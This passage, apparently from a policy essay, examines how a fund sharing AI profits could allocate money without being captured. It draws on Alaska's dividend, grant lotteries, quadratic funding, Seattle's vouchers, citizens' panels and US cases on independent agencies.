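Alaska's lawyers defended the law partly as an answer to dilution. They argued that if residents expected to share the income equally with a much larger population in 20 years, they would press for riskier investments and faster drilling to get their money sooner. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled against the state. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that even if the worry was sound, it could not justify paying people extra for years they had spent in Alaska before the law existed. He also rejected rewarding past contributions, because that might let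 states ration other services by length of residence. During the original debate, a state legislator had objected that Alaska could not have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

Alaska then paid everyone the same amount, starting with $1,000 each in 1982. Under its formula, the state took 21% of the fund's net income over the previous five years, about one average year's income, and divided half of that among eligible residents.

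The formula lasted until 2016. That year the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker, who faced a large budget gap, used his veto to cut it to $695.65 million. Each Alaskan got $1,022, about half of what they had expected. A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the dividend to be paid automatically.

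They lost in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), where the Alaska Supreme Court held that the amendment protected the money going into the fund but not the money coming out. Dividends therefore need the legislature's approval each year, like any other spending, and the governor can veto them. In the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, Wielechowski complained that governors and legislators could now ignore a law that required the payments.

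### The yearly fight over the dividend

Legislators have bargained over the amount ever since. *Politicized?*, from the conservative news site Must Read Alaska, reports that the governor's 2025 budget included about $3,900 per person, as the old formula required, but the legislature settled on $1,000. It argues that the dividend has tended to be higher in election years. The pattern is plausible but imperfect, since Fortune (2025) described the 2025 payment as the lowest since 2020, an election year.

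The 2026 dispute shows how the bargaining works. KYUK's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reported that a House committee had proposed a dividend of about $3,800. Paying it would have used nearly half of the state's $3 billion emergency reserve and required a three-quarters vote in each chamber. The House instead passed a $1,500 dividend, 21 to 19. Senate leaders wanted $1,000, and the final budget gave nearly 600,000 people $1,000 each, plus $200 each for energy costs.

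With that many recipients, every extra $100 on the dividend costs the state about $60 million. The $1,500 dividend in the House's draft budget would have cost about $300 million more than a $1,000 dividend. That difference is almost twice the draft's one-off $158 million increase for schools (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*).

People who defend the dividend reply that cutting it is a very unfair way to pay for schools. Brad Keithley, an Alaskan campaigner, argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026) that the cuts fall hardest on middle- and lower-income families. A $1,000 cut takes 5% of a $20,000 income but 0.5% of a $200,000 income, so cutting an equal payment works like taxing everyone the same amount. Alaska has no state income tax, so legislators have few fairer ways to fund schools.

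Politics has also reached the people who manage the fund. On 9 December 2021 its trustees voted five to one to dismiss the executive director, Angela Rodell, although the fund had grown from $51 billion to $81 billion since she took over in 2015. Alaska Public Media (2021) reported that Governor Mike Dunleavy had appointed or reappointed all five trustees who voted against her, but not the sixth. Rodell said she lost her job for opposing Dunleavy's plan to take more out of the fund than its rules allowed. Dunleavy had been elected on a promise of larger dividends.

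Lawyers hired by legislators to investigate found that the trustees had relied on a "deficient" performance review, but found no credible evidence that Dunleavy was involved (Anchorage Daily News, 2022). By Carpenter and Moss's standard this is not a proven case of capture, because a motive and a friendly board do not show that the governor caused the dismissal. But it does show that equal payments remove only one kind of power, since the trustees and the governor still had a great deal of say over the fund even though they could not choose which Alaskans got a dividend.

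### Do universal payments keep more support?

Supporters of universal payments often argue that these programs last because everyone would lose money if they were cut. A program for the poor alone has few powerful defenders, so politicians can cut it with little political risk. Hanna and Olken accept that this could change the result of their calculation, which compares the two approaches on the same budget, because voters might approve a larger budget if they all received a share.

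If paying everyone makes the budget *g* times as large, the break-even limit on capture becomes (*m* − *g*)/(*m* + *h*). With *m* = 5, *h* = 0 and a budget that doubles, the limit drops from 80% to 60%. This matters much more for a fund that depends on taxes than for one whose income comes from a contract such as the Windfall Clause, because the company owes the same amount however popular the payments are.

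The sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme made the best-known case for universal schemes in 1998. They compared 11 rich countries, mostly with data from the 1980s, and found that the countries that targeted benefits most narrowly at the poor tended to have smaller welfare budgets and to reduce inequality less. They called this the paradox of redistribution. They argued that middle-class voters will pay for a system that also benefits them and resent one that excludes them.

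However, Korpi and Palme's study is weak support for an equal AI dividend. The countries that did best combined basic benefits for all with pensions and sick pay that rose with earnings. Korpi and Palme criticized flat payments as well as narrowly targeted ones, since a flat sum is too small to satisfy the middle class, who then buy private insurance and lose interest in the public scheme.

Later research also found the pattern fading. Lane Kenworthy reported in a 2011 book that it had largely disappeared in data from the following decades. In 2013 Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist tested it with more countries and several data sources. They found that the link had become very weak and that, if anything, countries that targeted more now redistributed more, especially where they also spent a lot. A country can evidently combine generous welfare spending with a focus on the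 poor, perhaps because many targeted schemes reach far up the income scale and exclude only the rich.

Alaska's experience suggests a narrower version of the argument, in which universal support helps keep a payment from being abolished but does little to keep it from being cut. The dividend has survived every budget crisis since 1982, and even the leaders who wanted it small proposed $1,000 rather than nothing. But by 2025 Alaskans were getting about a quarter of the amount set by the formula.

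### Decisions that equal payments leave open

An equal payment still needs rules about who qualifies. Alaska pays its dividend only to people who lived in the state for the whole of the previous year, with some exceptions, and who apply every year. It also refuses it to people who were in prison for a felony during that year. These rules are reasonably clear and apply to everyone, which makes them much harder to abuse than a panel's judgement. But a government could still use them to punish its opponents, for example by disqualifying people for offences that protesters tend to commit.

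The problem is much worse for a global fund, because governments keep the lists. Myanmar denies citizenship to most of its Rohingya minority, so a fund that relied on its records would leave out some of the people who most need the money. As Hanna and Olken point out, most developing countries have no complete list of their people, and many people have neither a bank account nor a postal address. India has tried to solve this by giving more than a billion people an identity number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. A fund could use such a system, but it would then depend on the government that runs it.

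Someone must also decide how much to pay out and how much to save, which has become the main political question in Alaska. Generous payments now leave less for people not yet born, who cannot vote. This was part of the state's worry about dilution in the Zobel case.

Equal payments also leave nobody to pay for things that benefit everyone. Suppose that $8.35 billion, a year's 5% payout from the OpenAI Foundation, would fund a vaccine worth $5 to each person on Earth. If the foundation sent everyone $1 instead, hardly anyone would give that dollar to the vaccine project, because one dollar makes no difference to whether the project succeeds and each person would get the vaccine anyway if others paid. The money would then do a fifth as much good. Medical research, clean air and tests of AI models all have this problem to some degree.

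In June 2026 Alaska's governor vetoed $3.76 million of state support for Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children, in the same budget that set the dividend. His office said the reason was long-term financial stability, according to the Alaska Office of Management and Budget's *FY2027 Budget Bill (HB263) Veto Summary* (2026). The sum was about $6 for each person who got a dividend. Nobody offered Alaskans a choice between a $1,200 dividend without the vetoed Head Start money and a $1,194 dividend with it, and many of them might have preferred the second.

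A fund meant to support research and treat people fairly has to hold some money back from equal payments, and somebody has to choose how to spend it. The case for equal payments is strongest for money that would otherwise go to private individuals, and weakest for money that could buy public goods.

### A dividend for the whole world

The most ambitious plan for equal payments is the Windfall Trust, which began as one of the three sketches in the 2020 Windfall Clause report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, later took up the idea. By late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate organisation, according to its page on *The Windfall Trust*.

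Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the trust, sets out a version of the plan in *The Missing Institution*. She argues that AI companies built their systems from public data and centuries of shared knowledge, so everybody has a claim on the profits. She suggests that the public could ask for an income in exchange for letting the companies use copyrighted work without permission. Giving everyone an equal claim would avoid the problem with the 1980 Alaskan law, because the fund would not have to work out who had contributed more.

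Yelizarova thinks the original Windfall Clause is probably not strong enough to pay for this, because companies can hide, move or reinvest their profits to stay below the threshold. She considers three other sources of money: shares in AI companies, payments from firms that replace many of their workers with AI, and taxes that governments would pass on to an international fund. She acknowledges weaknesses in all three. Buying shares early means guessing which companies will grow rich. Collecting payments from firms would require AI companies to refuse service to customers who did not pay. The taxes would require governments to send money abroad, when many already struggle to tax powerful companies at home.

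She also wants people to have a firm legal right to their payments, and compares Alaska with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, who share their casino profits. Members receive between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year and, unlike Alaskans, have a protected right to the money under tribal law. However, the tribe has fewer than 20,000 members and decides membership by descent. A global trust would have no legislature or court of its own to enforce such a right.

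Handing out shares instead of cash has its own dangers. Yelizarova writes that Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, and that many people who needed money sold them cheaply to the future oligarchs. She credits Czechoslovakia's better result partly to a public information campaign. But Czech fund managers later stripped the assets of many of the companies they held on the public's behalf. In both countries, distributing the vouchers equally did not stop insiders from profiting.

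Yelizarova proposes that the trust start with the poorest communities, rather than with equal payments, and expand as the money grows. The Future of Life Institute also wants to start with the most vulnerable people. This makes good sense. With $8.35 billion a year, the fund could send everyone on Earth $1 or send the poorest 100 million people about $84 each, and Hanna and Olken's results strongly favour the second. But the trust would then have to decide which communities are the poorest, which governments to work with and when to move on to the next group. Equal payments are supposed to avoid such choices, and the trust might have to make them for decades, since even $488 billion a year would give everyone only $49.

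## Can money be allocated without a gatekeeper?

Equal payments need no panel, but they spread a fund's money too thinly to pay for a laboratory or a play. Several funders and economists have looked for ways to give each recipient a useful amount without a small group picking recipients one by one. Some funders draw lots. Others leave the choice to researchers, small donors, city residents or randomly chosen citizens. In all of these schemes somebody still decides who can take part, and how much power this gives them varies widely.

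### Drawing lots among good applications

A partial lottery is a random draw among applications that have passed a basic quality check. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for untested ideas in health research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Applicants write six pages without naming themselves. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is workable and could transform its field. Microsoft Excel assigns a random number to each application with at least two yes votes, and the council funds applications from the lowest number up until the money runs out.

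Suppose a council has 40 applications and can fund ten. If it funds the panel's top ten, an applicant loses the grant when a hostile reviewer pushes the application from 8th place to 12th. If the best 20 enter a draw instead, the application has a 50% chance in either place, and the reviewer would have to push it out of the top 20 to reduce that chance. The draw also discards little information, since reviewers' scores predict poorly which of two good proposals will turn out better.

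A lottery's protection for unpopular ideas depends on how many applications reach the draw. From 2013 to 2019 the New Zealand council received 394 applications. The panels rejected 308, the draw eliminated 30, and 56 won grants. The panels made 91% of the refusals, and applications that reached the draw had a 65% chance of winning. For an applicant with an unpopular idea, the panel was a much greater risk than the draw.

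The draw decides even less in Switzerland. *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, from the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), explains that since 2021 panels in all SNSF schemes have been allowed to draw lots, but only for proposals very close to the funding line. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that panels in one trial drew lots for 8 of 134 applications.

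From 2017, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation combined a jury with a lottery in its "Experiment!" programme. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes how staff cut each round to a shortlist of 80 to 120. A jury picked the best 15 to 20 of these, and the foundation then drew the same number from a lottery drum. The whole programme attracted more than 5,000 applicants over eight rounds, an average of over 600 a round, so staff probably rejected at least four in five before any outside expert or the lottery was involved.

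### Who applies and who wins

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its £10,000 small grants by lottery in 2022. Interim results after four rounds, reported in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, show that the non-white share rose from 25% to 35% of applicants and from 19% to 34% of winners. By these figures, non-white applicants were about 30% less likely to win than white applicants before the lottery and about 4% less likely after it.

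The rise in applications may be the more important result. Some people may have stayed away before because they thought a panel would refuse them, though a scheme that advertises its fairness may also attract people who had never heard of it. The results don't prove that the old panels were prejudiced, because the applicants changed at the same time as the selection method.

After the Volkswagen Foundation introduced a lottery, women's share of its grants rose from one in six to one in four, the same as their share of applicants. The foundation's evaluators attributed the rise to career stage. Junior researchers gained most from the lottery, and a larger share of them are women than among senior researchers.

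Another German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, holds its lottery before peer review. Applicants send at most 1,500 characters, staff check that they are eligible, and a draw picks 500 to write full proposals. Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports that 49.6% of applicants preferred the new method and 47.8% the conventional one. An early draw saves applicants who aren't drawn weeks of work, but reviewers still choose the winners, so it offers no protection from a biased panel.

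None of these results measure political opinions. A draw should protect a conservative sociologist in the same way as a junior one, but no funder has published figures that would show it.

### What the losers think

The usual objection to a lottery is that it can reject a much better project than one it funds. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes this criticism of schemes that give every proposal above a threshold the same chance. If every reviewer gives one proposal 9 out of 10 and another 6, and the threshold is 5, the draw may well fund the 6 and reject the 9. The Swiss and Volkswagen methods mostly avoid this by letting experts fund the clear winners first, but this returns some of the power the lottery took from them.

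The Volkswagen Foundation found no loss of quality when it chose projects by lottery, since 60% led to publications, the same share as for projects chosen by a jury. But the programme funded only 183 projects in total, and publication is a weak test of quality.

In New Zealand, 63% of the applicants who answered a survey accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40% would accept one for other grants. Among those from the 2013 to 2018 rounds, 78% of winners approved, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. The lottery also saved less effort than its supporters had hoped. Three-quarters of applicants said it didn't change how much time they spent on their application, probably because they still had to get past the panel.

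A lottery cannot protect a funder from its government. The New Zealand council's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) bar projects that would benefit a Russian state institution and allow the exclusion of projects that would benefit any other organisation the government names. Applicants must also explain how their work will advance Māori health. That is a reasonable priority for a health service, but researchers who object to ethnic criteria must still write the explanation, much like the American scientists who had to write inclusion plans.

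The government now intends to abolish the council and move its funding to a new board, according to eHealthNews.nz's *Changes ahead for health research funding* (2026). MBIE, the ministry in charge, says in *Research Funding New Zealand* that the board will be independent and that its funding will follow the government's investment plan. Presumably the board will decide whether to keep the lottery.

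### Ireland's income for artists

Ireland uses a draw to choose artists for a regular income that isn't tied to a project. From 2022 to 2025, a pilot scheme called Basic Income for the Arts paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week. More than 9,000 people applied, and officials found over 8,200 eligible before drawing names, according to the Irish Government's *Groundbreaking Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme grants awarded*.

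The officials rejected about 10% of applicants, while New Zealand's panels rejected 78%. The officials checked whether applicants were working artists and did not judge the art. Artists had the same 24% chance of funding whatever critics thought of their work.

The scheme shows why a fund might prefer a lottery to equal shares. Paying 2,000 people €325 a week costs about €34 million a year. If the government had split that equally among the 8,200 eligible applicants, each would have received €79 a week, which would help but probably wouldn't let anyone give up a second job.

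The draw also made the scheme easier to evaluate, because only chance separated the artists who received the money from the applicants who lost the draw. According to Smithsonian Magazine's summary of the results, recipients generally spent more time on their work, produced more of it and felt better. Particle.news' *Ireland Makes Artists’ Basic Income Permanent, Applications Open in May* gives an official estimate of €1.39 in social return for each €1 spent. Social return includes benefits to the artists and the public, so this doesn't mean the government got its money back.

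The government made the scheme permanent in February 2026. It will again draw 2,000 names and pay €325 a week for three years, with payments due to start before the end of 2026, according to the Irish Government's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme*. Winners must sit out the next three-year cycle, IrishCentral reports. This spreads the money among more artists and gives them less reason to please officials, since doing so cannot win a renewal. But their income also drops suddenly, softened by a three-month taper. *Ireland announces long-term income support for artists* (Abrams, 2026) reports that some artists from the pilot felt the government had left them in limbo while they waited to reapply.

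In Ireland, the definition of an artist acts as the gatekeeper. The Irish Government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* requires three approved proofs of professional practice and excludes amateurs and aspiring artists, although there is a route for recent graduates. Any proof that depended on a gallery, publisher or earlier grant would let the tastes of the people who run them affect who qualifies. A minister who wanted to exclude a kind of artist could also edit the list of proofs much more easily than interfere with 2,000 separate awards, but the change would be public and would apply to everyone.

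### Researchers who fund one another

*Collective allocation of science funding* (Bollen, Crandall and colleagues at Indiana University, 2013) proposed having scientists distribute research money themselves, without panels. Every qualified scientist would receive the same sum each year and have to pass on a fixed fraction of everything they received to other scientists. Nobody would write proposals. Once a year, scientists would choose recipients and amounts on a website.

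The researchers' example uses a yearly base of $100,000 and requires everyone to pass on half.

| Donations received from other scientists | Total, with the base | Kept for research | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The middle row shows the average total, *A*, once the system has settled. *A* = $100,000 + 0.5*A*, so *A* = $200,000. The average scientist keeps half of that, $100,000, which equals what the government pays in per scientist. A scientist whom nobody else supports still has $50,000 a year, and popular scientists have more to spend and more to give away.

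Letting researchers distribute funding by donating to one another treats unpopular views better than a panel might. Suppose a field has 90 researchers in one camp and ten in another, and all of them give only to their own side. Both camps still average $200,000 per researcher, because the ten share their own donations. A panel controlled by the 90 could leave the ten with nothing. If the ten gave half their donations to the other camp and got none back, their average total would fall to about $133,000, which is unfair, but they could keep working.

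The evidence that the system would work comes from a simulation. Bollen and colleagues assumed that scientists would donate to the people they cite, and ran the system on 37 million papers. The money ended up about as concentrated as real American grants. The amounts for individual scientists had a correlation of only 0.27 with the real ones, accounting for about 7% of the variation, so Bollen and colleagues are too generous in calling them highly similar. Even a close match would do little to recommend the system if the aim is to correct the mistakes panels make.

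The simulation's results also depend heavily on who counts as "qualified". It included anyone who had published in at least five years out of about a decade, which came to 867,872 names worldwide. A base of $100,000 for each would cost $87 billion a year. Whoever drew up the list would face heavy lobbying, because each new name would shrink everyone's share.

Friends could also trade donations. The researchers suggest barring gifts to close collaborators, former supervisors and colleagues at the same institution. They also suggest keeping donations confidential so that groups cannot check whether their members have kept a bargain. Somebody would have to track who has worked with whom, and confidentiality would make it harder for outsiders to notice a whole field shutting out a critic.

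### Matching small gifts

Quadratic funding lets ordinary donors direct a large fund through small gifts. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that each project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + √*c*₃ + …)²

where each *c* is one person's gift. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and the project gets 100² = $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, and the project gets 10² = $100, with nothing from the fund. The formula treats wide support as evidence that a project benefits many people.

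Quadratic funding is meant to fix the problem that stops people from paying for a vaccine out of an equal dividend. A $1 gift to an ordinary charity adds $1 to its funding, but under this formula the 100th person to give $1 raises a project's funding from $9,801 (99²) to $10,000 (100²), an increase of $199. That may make the gift worthwhile even for someone who gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Buterin and colleagues show that if people act independently and in their own interest, the formula funds each project at the ideal level.

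No fund could afford the full formula for long, so they also propose a weaker version that pays a fraction *a* of the full amount plus a fraction 1 − *a* of the plain total.

| Gifts | Total given | Full formula | With *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gifts of $1 | $100 | $10,000 | $1,090 |
| 4 gifts of $25 | $100 | $400 | $130 |
| 1 gift of $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The formula is easy to cheat. Someone could open 20 accounts and give $10 from each to a "project" that is really their own bank account. Even with *a* = 0.1, they would put in $200 and get back $580. Buterin and colleagues accept that the system could not work without identity checks.

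Real people can also cheat by agreeing to support one another. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each give $1,000 to a sham project and split the proceeds. With *a* = 0.1, the project gets $1.09 million and each member gets back $10,900. A member who secretly gives nothing still gets about $10,700 and keeps the $1,000, so Buterin and colleagues expect such groups to break up.

Two project owners can sustain a deal to back each other when a fund runs many rounds. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines such a deal. If each owner gives $100 to their own project, each project gets $100 under the full formula. If each gives $50 to their own and $50 to the other, each project gets $200. An owner who breaks the deal gains once but loses the other's support in every later round. Such deals are also hard to forbid, because honest owners may back each other's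 projects out of admiration for the work.

Similar weaknesses appear in voting systems that use square roots. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculated that an attacker with many false accounts could match all the honest votes on Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, for about $75,000, roughly 4,000 times less than under one vote per token. The calculation concerns votes rather than grants, and assumes that more honest voters would not turn out to resist.

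Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used quadratic funding for years, but it still has gatekeepers. A management team decides which projects to list, and donors prove who they are with social media accounts and a payment in tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). Buterin and colleagues foresaw that projects would be screened, since a philanthropist is unlikely to fund just anything. A team that controls the list can screen out an opinion before anyone can support it.

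Quadratic funding could also let people give money against a project, which would reduce its funding. If 100 people gave $1 for a project and 60 gave $1 against it, the project would get 40² = $1,600 instead of 100² = $10,000. This would help donors defund frauds, but it would also let a large group punish a view it disliked. A fund that wants to avoid viewpoint screening should leave this option out.

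### Vouchers

A voucher gives everyone the same amount of money but limits what they can spend it on. In regular election years, Seattle sends residents four $25 "democracy vouchers", which they can give to candidates for city office. People gain nothing by holding back a voucher they can't spend on themselves, so vouchers avoid the vaccine problem without a square-root formula.

The Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report* reports that only 45,773 residents used their vouchers, roughly one for every 11 of the 517,000 or so packets the city mailed. Candidates received $3.71 million, and running the programme cost $1.94 million, or 52 cents per dollar they received. Much of that cost is fixed, because the city has to mail vouchers whether or not residents use them. If residents had used all of the $9 million available, the same running costs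 would have been 22 cents per dollar.

City officials run a qualifying test but don't choose which politicians get the money. To qualify, candidates must collect signatures and $10 gifts from residents, which the city audits. In 2025, 13 of the 19 who signed up qualified. The test measures support rather than opinions, though it favours people who already have a network. Campaigns also collected 42% of the vouchers themselves, on forms, which gives candidates with many helpers an advantage that has little to do with merit.

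Grimes (2025) reports in *Seattleites Keep Their Model Campaign Finance Reform Program* that every winner in 2025 had joined Seattle's campaign voucher programme, and that voters renewed it for ten years that August with about 57% in favour. Bolts' *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing* quotes the Seattle Times editorial board's objection that vouchers have not limited independent spending by wealthy interests. A voucher fund for charities would have the same problem, since companies could pay for advertising that tells people where to send their vouchers.

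Several European governments have given young people a culture pass to spend on things like books and concerts, so they have had to decide what counts as culture. Spain left bullfights out of its €400 pass for 18-year-olds in 2022, and its Supreme Court overturned the exclusion the next year. Attitudes to bullfighting in Spain are strongly political, although the government could say that it had excluded an activity and not an opinion.

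### Fifty strangers and €25 million

Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress to a chemicals fortune, thought she should not have the power to decide where her inheritance went. In 2024 she put €25 million in trust and let 50 residents of Austria give it away. The research institute Foresight used a statistical process to select residents who varied in age, region and background, according to Fortune (2024). They met for six weekends and chose 77 organisations, which received between €40,000 and €1.63 million each.

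A large random group is hard to stack. If a population is evenly divided between two views, all three members of a random panel will share a view a quarter of the time, but the chance that 35 or more members of a panel of 50 will share a view is less than 1%. Members also serve only once, so they have no budget to protect and no donor to please, and lobbyists have no time to cultivate them in advance.

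The organisers had more influence than the members' independence might suggest. Engelhorn campaigns for taxes on wealth, and her project was called the Good Council for Redistribution. *Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* (Haselmayer, 2024) lists the few rules she set. Members could not fund political parties, profit-making ventures, or groups that were unconstitutional, hostile to life or inhumane. Most people would accept these rules, but someone has to decide which groups are inhumane, and activists on opposite sides of the abortion debate might disagree.

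The recipients included social and climate groups and some prominent left-wing organisations, according to NDTV's *Austrian Pro-Tax Heiress Gives $27 Million To Social, Climate, Left-Wing Groups*. Fifty typical Austrians may have liked those groups best, or the subject of the meetings may have influenced their choice. A second council with the same money and a neutral title would have been a good way to test which explanation was right.

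Foresight surveyed 1,002 people soon afterwards. Among those who had heard of the council, 60% thought it was a good thing and 8% thought it was a bad thing, while 55% considered it independent and 41% considered it representative. People on the left rated its legitimacy at 1.5 on average, on a scale from −4 to +4, and people in the centre and on the right rated it at 0.5. The council commissioned the survey, and Foresight had also picked the council's members, but the results are not especially flattering. Only a quarter of those asked knew that Engelhorn had not chosen the members herself.

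Each member earned €1,200 a weekend, twelve times what Austria paid members of its official climate council. Their pay came to €360,000 in total, or 1.4% of the money they gave away, not counting the costs of staff and meeting rooms. It probably helped people attend who could not have given up six weekends unpaid.

### How the six methods compare

| Method | Resistance to capture | Use of expertise | Cost |
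|---|---|---|---|
| Partial lottery | Good inside the draw, weak at the quality check | Experts remove weak projects | Panels still read the applications |
| Ireland's income for artists | Good while ministers leave the definition of an artist alone | Almost none | Probably low, since officials check documents and not quality |
| Peer-to-peer funding | Good against ministers, weaker against friends who trade donations | High, because everyone judges their own field | Probably low, but untested |
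| Quadratic funding | Weak without strict identity checks | Only what donors happen to know | Identity checks, audits and matching money |
| Vouchers | Good against officials, weaker against organised campaigns | Only what residents happen to know | 52 cents per dollar in Seattle |
| Citizens' panel | Hard to lobby, but the organisers set the subject | What members can learn in a few weekends | Low for large sums, high for small ones |

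Giving up expertise to resist capture is worthwhile only if it prevents a larger loss than it causes. By the break-even rule for equal payments, a fund that loses 30% of its money to capture and makes honest grants five times as good as cash does 3.5 units of good per dollar, assuming the captured money does neither good nor harm. A method that loses 5% but makes grants three times as good as cash does 2.85 units. The expert fund does more good in this case, but if it lost half its money to capture, it would do 2.5 units, less than the other method.

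Different methods suit different kinds of funding. Vouchers would be a poor way to choose between two cancer trials, because few residents could judge which was better, but a reasonable way to support local clubs and newspapers, whose users know them better than any panel does. Peer-to-peer funding suits basic research, because the relevant knowledge is spread across thousands of specialists. Lotteries suit small grants, because reading 1,000 applications closely enough to rank them can cost nearly as much as the grants are worth.

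A draw also lets a fund measure how much good its grants did by comparing winners with losers, as in Ireland, and then compare that with the good done by giving cash. Most funds that choose on merit cannot do this, which is one reason nobody knows how much better their grants are than cash.

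## Which rules make a fund hard to capture?

Every way of giving out money, even a lottery, depends on rules that a later government, donor or board may try to change or ignore. In 2025 the US government cut off the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's funding and removed the US Institute of Peace's board, although Congress had designed both bodies to be independent. The founder of an AI fund would have to guard against both kinds of attack, and should probably secure the money first, because the other protections are useless without it.

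### The source of the money

Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to pass federal money to local radio and television stations. It made the corporation a private nonprofit, barred federal officials from controlling it, and later began funding it two years ahead, so that politicians could not punish a programme by cutting that year's budget. President Trump accused the national broadcasters NPR and PBS of bias, and in July 2025 Congress took back the $1.1 billion it had promised for the next two years. The corporation began to close within weeks, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026.

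Many conservatives had long thought that public broadcasting leaned left, and Congress ended the funding by an open vote that affected every station. That is far more accountable than a secret veto. But the vote needed only a simple majority in each chamber, so advance funding gave very little protection.

A fund that owns its capital is much safer than one that depends on grants, because a hostile legislature would have to tax it heavily or seize its assets. Either is harder than withdrawing a grant and easier to challenge in court. Payments under a Windfall Clause contract would have similar protection, though they would stop if the company failed or moved its profits elsewhere.

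The Sanders bill protects the managing commission's budget better than the public's payments. Under the US Senate text, the fund would pay the commission's running costs, so Congress could not easily defund the commission. But the yearly 5% payout is only "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would have to vote for it each time.

The bill also bars any payout that requires selling shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, as Sanders told Roll Call and other reporters. Because the fund would own half of each company, a $350 billion payout would require the companies to pay $700 billion in total dividends, more than the whole S&P 500 paid in 2024. Commissioners who wanted to fund the payout would have a reason to press AI companies for cash that might otherwise go to research or safety.

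### Choosing the board

The bill's Independent Commission for Democratic AI would have seven members, with no more than four from the same party. The President would have to nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation.

| Seat | Who supplies the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Labour interests | Senate majority leader |
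| Experience of managing a large fund | Speaker of the House |
| Experience with AI | Senate majority leader |
| Experience with privacy | Speaker of the House |
| Public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

Commissioners could not own shares in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving office. These are strong rules against capture by the industry, though they would also exclude many of the people who know most about AI.

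The lists are a weaker protection against politicians. The majority leader and the Speaker would write all seven, though Sanders's office calls the names "bipartisan". For five seats they would have to consult the other party's senior committee member, but they could ignore the advice. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could send a single name.

When different parties control Congress and the White House, the lists would stop a president from appointing loyalists whom Congress had not proposed. If one party controls both, that party would choose all seven members. The party limit would not help much then, because it would still let the party hold four of the seven seats, and the other three could go to independents who agree with the President.

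The commissioners would serve five-year terms, which the bill does not stagger. If all seven started together, one president might later replace the whole commission at once. Staggering alone would not solve this, because a president would still fill five or six seats in four years if the terms were evenly spaced. Limiting a one-term president to three seats would require terms of more than nine years, which would also keep bad appointees in office longer.

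### Dismissing the board

Congress founded the US Institute of Peace in 1984 as an independent nonprofit to help resolve conflicts abroad. The President appointed 12 of its 15 board members with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only in limited circumstances. The other three seats were reserved for the secretaries of state and defence and the president of the National Defense University.

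On 14 March 2025 Trump dismissed the appointed members without citing any of the permitted grounds. The three remaining members, who all worked under him, replaced the institute's president. Three days later government agents, including DOGE staff, entered the headquarters and expelled its leaders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*. The three members also handed the building to another government agency.

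In May Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the takeover was "a gross usurpation of power" and void. The D.C. Circuit suspended her ruling 39 days later. *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025) explains that calling the institute a nonprofit made no difference, because a corporation counts as part of the government if a special law creates it, it serves government aims, and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The judges also found that the institute probably used executive power, partly because it brokered peace talks and gave grants, fellowships and training to foreigners. Courts could easily reach the same conclusions about a fund that Congress created to share AI wealth with the whole world.

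The institute's lawyers are still fighting over the building. In September 2026 the appeals court stopped the administration from carving Trump's name into it but left the takeover in place, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *The Court Blocked the Carving* (2026), an AI-written comparison of news coverage.

The Supreme Court has since made protection against dismissal much weaker for American bodies in general. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided by six votes to three on 29 June, concerned Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The law let a president remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court held that this limit was unconstitutional because the FTC uses executive power, which the Constitution gives to the President. It overruled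 *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners and that Congress had relied on when designing other independent agencies.

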